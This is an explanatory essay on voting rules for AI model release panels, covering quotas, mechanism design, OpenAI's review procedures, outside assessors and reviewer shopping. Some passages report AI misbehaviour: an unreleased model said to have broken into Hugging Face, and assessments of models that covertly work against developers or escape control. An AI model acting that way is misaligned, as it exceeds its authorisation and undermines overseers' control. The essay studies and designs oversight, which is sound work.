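# Combining safety reviewers' judgements on AI model deployment without payments

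## The deployment decision, the reviewers and what having no payments rules out

Before a developer releases an AI model, its own safety staff, outside evaluators, a government institute and sometimes other AI systems may examine the model for danger. They often disagree, and somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, refuse it, or release it to a limited degree. A voting rule, set in advance, combines their judgements into one decision. The design of such rules belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual views into collective choices, and to mechanism design, which studies how people behave once they know the rule. Mechanism designers often charge or pay participants according to what they report. A safety panel mostly cannot do that, so the voting rule itself has to provide the incentives that payments would otherwise create.

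### The decision and a panel of five

A reviewer is any person, organisation or AI system whose judgement on a model's safety counts in the decision. Each of $n$ reviewers submits a report $r_i$, which may be an approval or refusal, a probability, or a recommended degree of release. A rule $f$ turns the reports into a decision, $d = f(r_1, \dots, r_n)$. The designer fixes $f$ beforehand, and the reviewers know it when they report.

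The simplest rule is an approval quota, written k-of-n, which releases the model if at least k of the n reviewers approve. When k equals n, the rule is unanimity and every reviewer has a veto, the power to stop a release alone. Any rule can err in two ways, by releasing an unsafe model (a false release) or by holding back a safe one (a false refusal).

In an invented example, five reviewers each approve a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Before review, the probability that the model is unsafe is 0.2, and a false release is 20 times as bad as a false refusal. If a false refusal counts as a loss of 1, releasing without review has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The ratio between them is the cost-weighted odds, κ, which equals the prior odds that the model is unsafe times the loss from a false release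 divided by the loss from a false refusal. Here κ = (0.2 / 0.8) × 20 = 5, so releasing has the lower expected loss only when the evidence is more than five times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. A single approval is not enough, because it is only 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 times as likely.

The basic panel also makes the generous assumption that reviewers err independently of one another, given the model's true state. This means that the error correlation ρ, the degree to which reviewers err on the same models (measured separately for safe and unsafe ones), is zero. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) used six open-weight language models to review items from six safety datasets and combined their verdicts by majority. On harmless items, the average reviewer's false-alarm rate rose from 56.5% in a control where the peer stayed silent to 87.5% when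 all six received a peer message with the wrong label. The panel's rate rose from 43.0% to 100%. The reviewers were judging single items, not release decisions, but the majority vote, which had filtered out some individual errors in the control, amplified them when the reviewers shared a misleading context.

Some decisions have more than two options. For example, reviewers might choose among five release levels: no release (0), access for a few outside testers (1), access for vetted organisations (2), public access with the riskiest functions switched off (3) and general release (4). A reviewer's preferred level is the one she likes best.

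### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they have different evidence about the same fact. For example, one team may have attacked the model for a month and found that it could assist a cyberattack, while another ran only biology tests and found nothing. If each saw the other's results, they might well vote the same way. The remedy is to pool what they know, by sharing findings or by choosing a quota that fits how often such reviewers err.

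Reviewers who agree on all the evidence can still accept different amounts of risk. Suppose two reviewers both think there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. One considers a false release 5 times as bad as a false refusal, so her expected loss is 0.5 from release and 0.9 from refusal, and she approves the model. Her colleague considers a false release 20 times as bad, which raises the expected loss from release to 2, and refuses. Neither has made a mistake, and sharing evidence would not resolve their disagreement. They need a compromise, or someone with the authority to decide how much worse a false release is than a false refusal.

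Reviewers may also have private interests. One who owns shares in the developer, works for a rival or hopes for the next contract may want a model released despite believing it is unsafe, or blocked despite believing it is safe. Pooling fails when reviewers act on these interests because their reports no longer reflect their evidence, and a compromise would give weight to interests that deserve none. Disclosure, recusal and careful selection of the panel help more with this problem than any method of combining reports.

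*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) draws part of this distinction for online organisations: voting can aggregate information where a correct answer exists, but at least partly aggregates preferences where none does. The paper also acknowledges that whether a correct answer exists is itself controversial when facts mix with values. They mix in release decisions, since what counts as "unsafe" depends on how much harm one will tolerate. A large part of the designer's difficulty is also that a refusal given without reasons doesn't show whether it came from evidence, caution or self-interest.

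### What payments do elsewhere

A payment, or transfer, is money whose amount depends on what a reviewer reports. A fixed salary or fee is not one. The classic example is the pivotal payment, the best-known member of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) family of mechanisms. Participants state what each outcome is worth to them, the rule picks the outcome with the highest total, and each participant pays for the loss that her presence causes the others. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the charge as

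$$p_i = \max_{\omega} \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(\omega) - \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(\omega^*)$$

where $b_j(\omega)$ is what participant $j$ says outcome $\omega$ is worth and $\omega^*$ is the outcome chosen. The first term is the best the others could have had without $i$, and the second is what they actually get.

Suppose the five reviewers could pay. In thousands of dollars, release is worth 30 to A, 20 to B and 10 to C, while D would give 25 and E would give 45 to prevent it. The total is 60 − 70 = −10, so the panel refuses. Without E, the remaining values sum to +35 and the panel would have released the model, so E pays 35. Without D, they sum to +15, so D pays 15. A, B and C pay nothing because removing any one of them would not change the decision. If A exaggerates and claims 45, the total becomes +5, the panel releases the model, and A owes 40 for an outcome worth 30 to him. If A is honest but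 D claims she would give only 10 to prevent release, the panel also releases the model. D saves her payment of 15 but gets a release she would have given 25 to avoid. No reviewer can do better than to report the true figure, whatever the others report.

The guarantee covers only individuals acting independently. If A and B each claim 1,000, the model is deployed and neither pays anything, because neither claim alone changes the outcome. *Aggregation* lists collusion among VCG's weaknesses, along with fake identities, which let one participant do the same thing without a partner.

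Payments can draw out what people believe as well as what they want. In *Binary Decisions in DAOs*, Braz, Correia and Poças (2026) design a rule for the expert council of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose rules run as code on a blockchain. Each expert submits one number, positive for approval and negative for rejection, and the sign of the sum decides. Pivotal experts incur the charge just described. An automatic test later classifies the decision as a success or a failure. After a success, every expert gets back any charge they incurred, plus an equal share of a budget. After a failure, every expert pays any such charge a second time and also loses an amount equal to that share.

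In the worked example there are three experts and the share is 8. Expert 3 gains 1 personally if the council approves, but believes rejection has a 75% chance of success and approval only 50%. The bonus outweighs the private gain, so the expert reports −3. The other two report +12 and −10, the total is −1, and the council rejects. If that turns out well, all three receive 8. If it turns out badly, the one expert who was not pivotal loses 8 and the two pivotal ones lose 26 and 12. With half the budget, the reports shrink to +8, −6 and −1, and the council approves, although the experts' pooled beliefs still favour rejection. The stakes therefore have to be large enough to outweigh the experts' private interests, but the designer cannot work out the required size beforehand because it depends on what the experts privately know and want.

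### Why a reviewer's pay should not follow the vote

Little of this applies to safety review. The council design needs an observable result, and Braz and colleagues exclude organisations whose aims can't be measured. When a panel refuses a model, nobody learns whether it would have been safe, so the reviewers who blocked it can't be rewarded for being right or penalised for being wrong. A released model may run for a year without incident and still be unsafe. If it causes a disaster, the damage may exceed anything a reviewer could pay.

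Somebody also has to rule on whether a harm occurred and whether the model caused it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), which proposes outcome-based penalties for companies that deploy AI, does not stop a deployer who controls this ruling from corrupting the penalty. Only an independent institution can prevent that. The council design also assumes that after public discussion, one expert's remaining private information would teach another expert nothing. This assumption fits safety review badly, because reviewers who ran different tests would still have private information that could teach each other something.

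The plain pivotal payment needs no observed outcome, but it adds up what the result is worth to the reviewers themselves, so a shareholder's stake in the release counts in full. It would draw out honest reports of exactly the interests that a safety panel ought to ignore. Also, if pay is allowed to depend on how reviewers vote, whoever sets the pay can buy votes, and the public has less reason to trust a verdict even if nobody has bought it.

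Without payments, reviewers can't credibly report how strongly they feel. Suppose the five score release from −10 to +10, and the sign of the sum decides. C favours release only slightly, but nothing discourages C from scoring +10 instead of +2. The other reviewers can exaggerate in the same way, so everyone gives an extreme score and the rule becomes a majority vote. The sum is 30 − 20 = +10 and the model is released, even though D and E together oppose release more strongly than the other three favour it.

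Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, prove that without payments, the only rules that are both efficient and truthful are dictatorships, in which one participant always gets the outcome she likes best. A rule is efficient if no other rule would make some participants better off on average and none worse off. It is truthful if each participant does best on average by being honest when the others are honest. The result holds for two or more outcomes and for almost any correlation between participants' preferences. The proof shows that under any efficient rule that is not a dictatorship, at least one participant gains by scoring her best outcome at the top of the scale and her worst at the bottom, which is the exaggeration just described.

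It is less clear how much this should matter to a safety panel, because efficiency in this theorem means the reviewers' own satisfaction, which is not the panel's purpose. The panel loses nothing useful when a rule ignores the strength of a reviewer's private interest, but it does lose something when the rule cannot distinguish a mild worry from grave alarm. The theorem also assumes that any combination of preferences can occur, so it does not cover reviewers who all want the same thing and differ only in their evidence. If a rule makes the best possible use of such reviewers' reports, misreporting cannot improve the decision for any of them.

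Ignoring the intensity of reviewers' preferences does limited damage when the decision is only to approve or refuse. As Kikuchi and Koriyama recount, Azrieli and Kim (2014) showed that with two outcomes and independent preferences, the best truthful rules are weighted majority votes, so using intensity would not give the designer a better scheme. A better scheme can exist when preferences are correlated, which seems likelier among safety reviewers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) deliberately discards intensity in a method for combining people's views on how an AI system should behave. The method reduces each report on each query to a direction, for or against, so that nobody gains by exaggerating the strength of their preference.

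### Sincere votes, pivotal votes and strategyproof rules

A sincere vote follows the reviewer's own evidence or preference, regardless of how others vote. A reviewer is pivotal if changing her vote would change the outcome, given the other votes. A rule is strategyproof if no reviewer can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Strategyproofness is stricter than the truthfulness in Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem, which requires honesty to be best only on average.

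Many natural rules fail this test once there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the panel picks the release level with the most votes, and ties go to the lower level. A and B vote for level 4, C for 2, D for 1, and E, the most cautious, sincerely votes for 0. Level 4 wins, which is the worst result for E. If she had overstated how much release she wants and voted for level 1, levels 1 and 4 would have tied and the model would have been released at level 1.

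The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently, shows that repairs to this particular rule will not solve the problem. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state it for rules that always return a single winner from three or more alternatives and put no limits on the preferences voters may have. Every such rule has at least one of these features:

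- one fixed voter always gets her favourite (a dictatorship);
- some alternative never wins, however people vote;
- in some situation a voter gains by misreporting.

Conitzer and Walsh point out that strategic voting gives more influence to voters who are good at guessing how others will vote, and that it destroys information. For a safety panel, the lost information is probably the worse harm, because the record of votes no longer shows what the reviewers thought of the model.

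Randomising the decision helps little. Gibbard showed in 1977 that every strategyproof lottery is a mix of rules in which a single voter decides and rules in which at most two outcomes can win. Drawing one of the five reviewers at random to approve or refuse would release an unsafe model 30% of the time. It is more useful to assume that reviewers have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a preferred level and likes other levels less the further they lie from it on either side. The panel can then adopt the median of the preferred levels, and no reviewer can gain by misreporting.

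The other way out is to ask a question with only two answers. If a rule never counts an approval against release, a reviewer who wants the model released never does worse by approving. With the other votes fixed, either her vote makes no difference or it is pivotal, in which case approving leads to release and refusing leads to refusal. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a reviewer who wants refusal. Every approval quota, from 1-of-5 to 5-of-5, meets this condition. A rule that releases on three or four approvals but refuses on five, treating unanimity as a sign of groupthink, does not meet it, because when the other four have approved, a reviewer who wants release must vote against it.

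These rules also resist manipulation by groups, unlike the pivotal payment. If a bloc wants release and all its members already approve, switching some of their votes to refusal cannot help. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022) ties this resistance to a form of the same monotonicity condition, slightly loosened to allow for indifferent voters.

The designer can choose among many rules in this family. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves that with an odd number of voters, simple majority is the only strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and both outcomes alike. A safety panel has good reason to treat the outcomes unequally, since one mistake is 20 times as bad as the other, and it can then use any other quota. It can also give reviewers unequal weights. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (Athanasoglou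 and Bonkoungou, 2024) gives the example of a hiring committee in which full professors have four votes, associate professors two and assistant professors one, and that rule is also strategyproof.

Strategyproofness only makes votes match what reviewers want, so a reviewer with shares in the developer will sincerely vote for release. The argument also assumes that the other reviewers' votes would not change a reviewer's preference. This fits reviewers who differ in risk tolerance or private interest, but not reviewers with different evidence, who would learn from one another's votes. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) explains that majority rule then fails to elicit honest votes because a vote matters only when it changes the outcome, so a voter does best to consider what would have to be true for that to happen. Under unanimity, a reviewer's approval matters only if the other four have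 approved, and their approvals are evidence that her own tests did not give her.

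## Deciding who reviews, what they vote on and who can overrule them

So far we have assumed a fixed panel whose votes are final. In practice, someone appoints the reviewers, and someone else may be free to ignore them. A reviewer may miss the deadline, and a developer whose model fails review may resubmit it a month later. A designer has to decide how to handle these points before choosing a quota, because any of them can undo the protection a high quota appears to offer.

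### Appointment and the final say at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's chair and members and may renew the members' one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the procedure has no voting quota.

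Leadership then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. It can do so without the group's participation because OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors may reverse the decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews these decisions, became an independent oversight committee in September 2024 (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

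In voting theory terms, this is close to a rule with one voter. It has some advantages, since one identifiable person answers for the decision and a divided or slow committee cannot hold it up. But that person also chooses the advisers, and their one-year renewable terms give them a reason not to displease leadership.

The power to appoint reviewers can matter more than the quota. Suppose half the candidates for the five-member panel are strict and approve an unsafe model with probability 0.1, while the other half are lenient and approve it with probability 0.5. The average is 0.3, the figure assumed for the illustrative panel. Under a 4-of-5 quota, five strict reviewers would approve an unsafe model about 0.05% of the time, five lenient ones 19% of the time, and five drawn at random from a large pool 3.1% of the time. Strict reviewers would presumably reject more safe models too, so the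 designer can't simply appoint the strictest candidates. A random draw at least prevents the developer from setting the error rate through its appointments.

OpenAI has been revising its procedure since August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, appeared to be nearing the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the higher of the framework's two danger levels. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September, however, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical level under the Preparedness Framework, and no rewritten edition seems to have appeared by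 the end of November. OpenAI was also still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September.

The most recent account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026. A model now needs a safety review before it advances to each new stage, from research through internal use to public release. The board's committee oversees the resulting determinations. They "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which doesn't guarantee that the group sees every one.

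OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI itself judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company does not deploy the model without further mitigation. If it is, the company documents why, drawing on recommendations from the SAG and from outside experts "as available and appropriate".

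OpenAI's review process can stop a release even without a binding vote. In September 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Working out how often leadership departs from the SAG's advice would require both the group's recommendations and leadership's decisions. Employees may request a summary of the recommendations, within limits for sensitive information.

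### Other developers

Many developers now publish documents of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, one of which is risk governance. It also notes that new legislation increasingly treats these documents as a means of outside accountability. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, lists internal and external oversight among the features they share.

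A company can oversee deployment without having reviewers vote. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework left the judgement to an unspecified corporate governance body, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework left it to a leadership team, which could approve the model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. None of the three documents set a quota or explained how to combine reviewers' votes. The companies revise these policies often, so a designer should check the current version.

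The lack of a published rule makes it hard to judge a process from outside. If an official body can choose its procedure each time it decides, nobody can calculate how often it will pass an unsafe model, and its members can't work out how their votes will affect the decision.

### Verdicts that bind and verdicts that advise

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long asked advisory committees of outside experts to vote, while remaining free to disagree with them. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's actions, which were in line with 262 of the votes (88%).

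The agency approved the drug in 142 of the 147 cases (97%) where a committee favoured its first approval, but withheld approval in only 40 of the 60 cases (67%) where a committee opposed it. In some of the other 20 cases, the agency may have approved the drug after the company returned with new data, rather than overruling its advisers on the same evidence.

By contrast, an earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of its committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015, and was stricter than the committees in about three quarters of those disagreements. The two studies cover different years and different sets of votes, and together they give little support to a general claim that the final decision-maker will be laxer or stricter than the panel.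 They do suggest that an authority departs from an advisory vote often enough for the designer to plan for it.

The FDA is also a public regulator that does not earn revenue from the drugs it approves. A developer deciding on its own model has a commercial reason to release it, so when it departs from advice, it might favour release more than the FDA does.

To see what overrides can do, suppose the five reviewers use a 4-of-5 quota and leadership releases one in three of the models they refuse. That is the proportion in Daval and colleagues' unfavourable votes, borrowed only for illustration. If leadership's overrides have nothing to do with whether the model is safe, the chance of releasing an unsafe one becomes

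$$0.031 + 0.969 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.35$$

This is worse than the 0.30 that a single reviewer with a binding vote would achieve.

Overrides do less harm if leadership knows something the panel doesn't, but that evidence would have to be strong. The panel refuses 96.9% of unsafe models and 8.1% of safe ones, so a refusal is about 12 times as likely to come from an unsafe model. That multiplies the cost-weighted odds, κ, from 5 to about 60. For an override to have the lower expected loss, leadership would therefore need evidence at least 60 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If leadership knows that the tally was three approvals to two refusals, the requirement falls to about 9 times. An advisory panel should therefore report its tally as well as its verdict, because leadership should defer much less to a narrow refusal than to a unanimous one.

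The designer can also make only the panel's refusals binding, so that leadership may refuse a model that the panel approved but may not release one that the panel refused. The chance of a false release then cannot exceed the panel's own 3.1%, whatever leadership wants. However, the 8.1% of safe models that the panel refuses stay off the market, even when leadership has good reason to think the panel is wrong. This rule suits a setting in which a false release is 20 times as bad as a false refusal. It also gives leadership a stronger motive to pick lenient reviewers, so it works best when someone else appoints them.

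### Outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations had agreed to work temporarily inside the company and examine its unreleased models. Depending on what each evaluation needs, assessors may receive resources including model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes considerable differences between the four engagements.

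| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
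| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

None of these terms gives an assessor a vote on release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessments as "additional evidence" that helps inform the company's deployment decisions. Under the definition used here, the four count as reviewers only to the extent that the decision-maker considers their findings.

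OpenAI also has a large say in who assesses it and what they see. It chose the four organisations and in many cases approves the individual members of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. thezvi argues that these terms fall well short of that, and that none of the four engagements tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a similar complaint, and said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things.

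Instead of a vote, the assessors have some freedom to publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude. It may use what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. This gives OpenAI a reason not to suppress a finding, since readers would learn that something was missing, but it does not stop OpenAI from releasing a model before the report comes out.

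One assessor can also examine several developers on a common plan. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies escape control. METR stated that no redaction had removed information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A common study makes it harder for any one company to argue for a narrower scope, although here too participation was voluntary.

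It is not yet settled whether outsiders will gain power over releases. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have. Such a rule needs to name who judges whether the safeguards are adequate, or the developer ends up judging its own.

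### Ties, abstentions and missed deadlines

A reviewer may fall ill, run out of time or decide that they cannot judge, and a 4-of-5 quota does not specify how to count the missing vote. If it counts as a refusal, all four remaining reviewers must approve the model, whereas if it counts as an approval, only three of them must. The table gives the chance that the illustrative panel releases a model under each default.

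| Reviewers missing | Silence counts as refusal: unsafe model | Silence counts as refusal: safe model | Silence counts as approval: unsafe model | Silence counts as approval: safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 92% | 3.1% | 92% |
| One | 0.8% | 66% | 8.4% | 95% |
| Two | 0% | 0% | 22% | 97% |

With one reviewer missing, the chance of a false release changes tenfold depending on whether silence counts as a vote for or against release. With two missing, counting silence as a vote against blocks every model, while counting it as a vote for passes more than a fifth of the unsafe ones. Both defaults also invite abuse. If silence blocks a release, a reviewer can veto it by never replying, without giving a reason that anyone could challenge. OpenAI's framework rules out this kind of filibuster. If silence lets a release through, the developer gains from tight deadlines and from handing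 over the evidence late.

Using alternates avoids most of these problems. If the rule names them in advance and calls one in whenever a reviewer drops out, the panel keeps five voters and its original error rates. The deadline has to move, because the alternate needs time to study the evidence. If no alternate is available, the rule can limit both kinds of abuse by counting silence as refusal for a fixed period and then requiring the panel to publish the reason for the delay.

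Abstentions should be counted separately from refusals. A reviewer who tested only for biological risks may have no view on a model's cyber capabilities. If her abstention counts as a refusal, she has to either block the release or approve something she has not examined. It is better to ask each reviewer to vote only on the risks she can assess.

Ties can arise when a panel decides by majority and an even number of members vote. Suppose four of the five reviewers are present. They pass an unsafe model 8.4% of the time if a 2–2 split means refusal, 35% if it means release, and 22% if one of the four is the chair and the chair's side wins ties. A fixed quota such as 3-of-4 prevents ties because the votes either reach it or do not. Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's decision-making practices, includes no quorum, tie rule or ordinary deadline. OpenAI can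 manage without these rules because the chair of its Safety Advisory Group decides for the group, and leadership can decide without the group.

Evidence can be missing as well as votes. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

Members of the European Union's scientific panel vote to raise a concern, whereas a release panel votes to approve a model, so if the EU panel does nothing, the model stays available. The European Commission selects the panel's independent experts. Under the EU's AI Act, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Issuing an alert takes a simple majority of the panel's members.

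Suppose the five illustrative reviewers worked this way, with three votes needed for an alert. Each recognises an unsafe model with probability 0.7, so together they would raise the alert 84% of the time. If two of them never replied, the remaining three would all have to vote for the alert, and the figure would fall to 34%. Under a rule that requires four of the five to approve deployment and counts silence as refusal, the same two absences would block the model.

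An alert also does not oblige the Commission to act, though it may respond by requesting information, evaluating the model and eventually restricting it. Keeping a model available unless the Commission acts is easier to defend when the model is already in use, because restricting it over a false alarm would disrupt people who rely on it. It would be a poor default for a body meant to stop dangerous models before release.

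### Trying several reviewers

A developer that needs only one approval, and can choose where to seek it, has a simple strategy. It asks one reviewer, and if she refuses it asks another. Suppose it can try three independent reviewers, each of whom passes an unsafe model with probability 0.3. All three refuse with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so the model gets its approval with probability

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$$

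With five reviewers to try, the probability is 0.83. The developer has in effect replaced a single reviewer's judgement with a 1-of-3 or 1-of-5 quota that nobody chose.

The damage is worse if the earlier refusals stay secret. With three reviewers to ask, a safe model obtains at least one approval 99.9% of the time and an unsafe model 65.7% of the time. An approval is therefore only 0.999 / 0.657 ≈ 1.5 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one, compared with 3 times when the developer had only one reviewer to ask. If the public learns that two reviewers refused before the third approved, it has evidence that the model is unsafe, since that sequence is about 16 times as likely with an unsafe model as with a safe one. Requiring developers to register every review before it begins and to publish every result would therefore remove most of the benefit of shopping around.

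These figures assume that reviewers err independently. If they all use the same tests and miss the same dangers, an unsafe model's chance of approval stays close to 30% even when the developer tries a second reviewer. Correlated errors make a panel's vote less reliable, but they also mean that shopping for a lenient reviewer helps developers less. Developers would therefore do best by looking for reviewers with unusual methods or low standards.

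Under California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Supporters of the idea call these bodies independent verification organisations. Assessors' access would depend on the auditing terms each body proposed when it applied for designation. A developer could choose which body to approach, and certification would strengthen the developer's position in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification would be voluntary, so the bodies would have no vote on release.

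State designation ensures that reviewers meet a minimum standard, but developers still have a reason to pick the most lenient designated body. The bodies also have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again, even when their fee is fixed. Having the state assign a body to each developer, at random or in rotation, would deal with both problems, though the assigned body might not have the most relevant expertise for the model.

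### Submitting a refused model again

The same arithmetic applies when a developer returns to the same panel. A 4-of-5 panel passes an unsafe model 3.1% of the time, by a calculation that belongs with the choice of quota. If the developer submits the model ten times and the panel judges it afresh each time, the chance that it passes at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.031)^{10} \approx 0.27$$

This is nine times the rate that the quota seems to guarantee. Reviewers remember what they found, so they are unlikely to give ten fresh verdicts on an unchanged model. The 27% figure therefore best describes the risk when the reviewers change each time or the panel ignores its own record.

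A ban on resubmission would be too severe, because the panel refuses about 8% of safe models at the first attempt. Allowing a second attempt reduces that to 0.7% but raises an unsafe model's chance of passing from 3.1% to 6.1%. Further attempts would help almost only unsafe models. The probability that a model is unsafe rises from a prior of 20% to 75% after one refusal and 97% after two, so a panel that starts from 20% at each submission ignores the evidence from its earlier refusals.

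Most developers will change the model before submitting it again. OpenAI's procedures allow for this. The SAG can recommend better safeguards or different deployment conditions, and under the Frontier Governance Framework the company does not deploy a model whose risks are too high unless it adds mitigations that sufficiently reduce them. Neither document limits how often a revised model may be resubmitted, and a limit might do harm if the revisions really made the model safer.

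A developer who knows which tests a model failed can improve its performance on those tests without removing the danger. If such a revision raised each reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe model from 0.3 to 0.5, the panel would have a 19% chance of approving it on a single submission. The designer can require the developer to explain what changed and why it addresses the reasons for refusal, and can have reviewers add tests that the developer has not seen.

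A higher quota for resubmissions also helps. If the panel requires four approvals at the first attempt and all five at each of the next nine, an unsafe model's chance of passing at least once falls from 27% to about 5%, again assuming fresh verdicts. A safe model that fails at first still has a 59% chance of passing at each later attempt.

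## Setting the number of approvals required

The 3.1% rate of false releases under a 4-of-5 quota follows from each reviewer's error rate, and the same arithmetic shows which quota has the lowest expected loss. This calculation assumes that reviewers vote sincerely and err independently. However, a quota, especially one requiring unanimity, can give reviewers a reason to vote against their own evidence. Reviewers who use similar tests probably don't err independently, and if they don't, a quota may protect the public much less than it seems to.

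### What more reviewers can achieve

The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is the classic argument for settling questions of fact by majority vote. It assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter picks it with the same probability, and that voters err independently. If that probability is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. Adding voters makes the group less accurate if the probability is below one half, so a single voter would do better. Feld and Grofman recount an extension to voters of unequal accuracy, in which the majority of a very large group is almost always right as long as the voters' average accuracy exceeds one half.

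A safety reviewer has one accuracy on safe models and another on unsafe ones. The five illustrative reviewers judge 90% of safe models and 70% of unsafe models correctly. Both accuracies are above 50%, so the theorem applies to both. Under majority rule, five such reviewers pass 16% of unsafe models, fifteen pass 5%, and twenty-five pass fewer than 2%.

If the panel were very large and its members independent, the exact quota would hardly matter. About 90% of reviewers would approve a safe model and about 30% would approve an unsafe one, so any quota between those figures would separate safe models from unsafe ones. A high quota can also work where majority rule fails. Suppose a danger is so subtle that each reviewer approves the model with probability 0.6. Under majority rule, five reviewers would approve it 68% of the time, and a larger panel would approve it more often. If release required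 80% approval, the model would pass 34% of the time with five reviewers and 17% with ten. Safety panels are usually small, though, so the designer has to choose the quota with some care.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The jury theorem treats all mistakes as equally bad. To weigh them, let $A$ be the chance that at least k of n reviewers approve. If each approves independently with probability $p$, then

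$$A = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

This gives one value for safe models and another for unsafe ones. The expected loss is the probability that the model is safe, times the cost of a false refusal, times $1 - A_{\text{safe}}$, plus the probability that it is unsafe, times the cost of a false release, times $A_{\text{unsafe}}$. Dividing everything by the probability that the model is safe and the cost of a false refusal leaves

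$$L = (1 - A_{\text{safe}}) + \kappa A_{\text{unsafe}}$$

On this scale, refusing every model has a loss of 1 and releasing every model has a loss of κ, which is 5 in the running example. A single reviewer has a loss of 0.1 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.6, so refusing every model would be better than relying on her.

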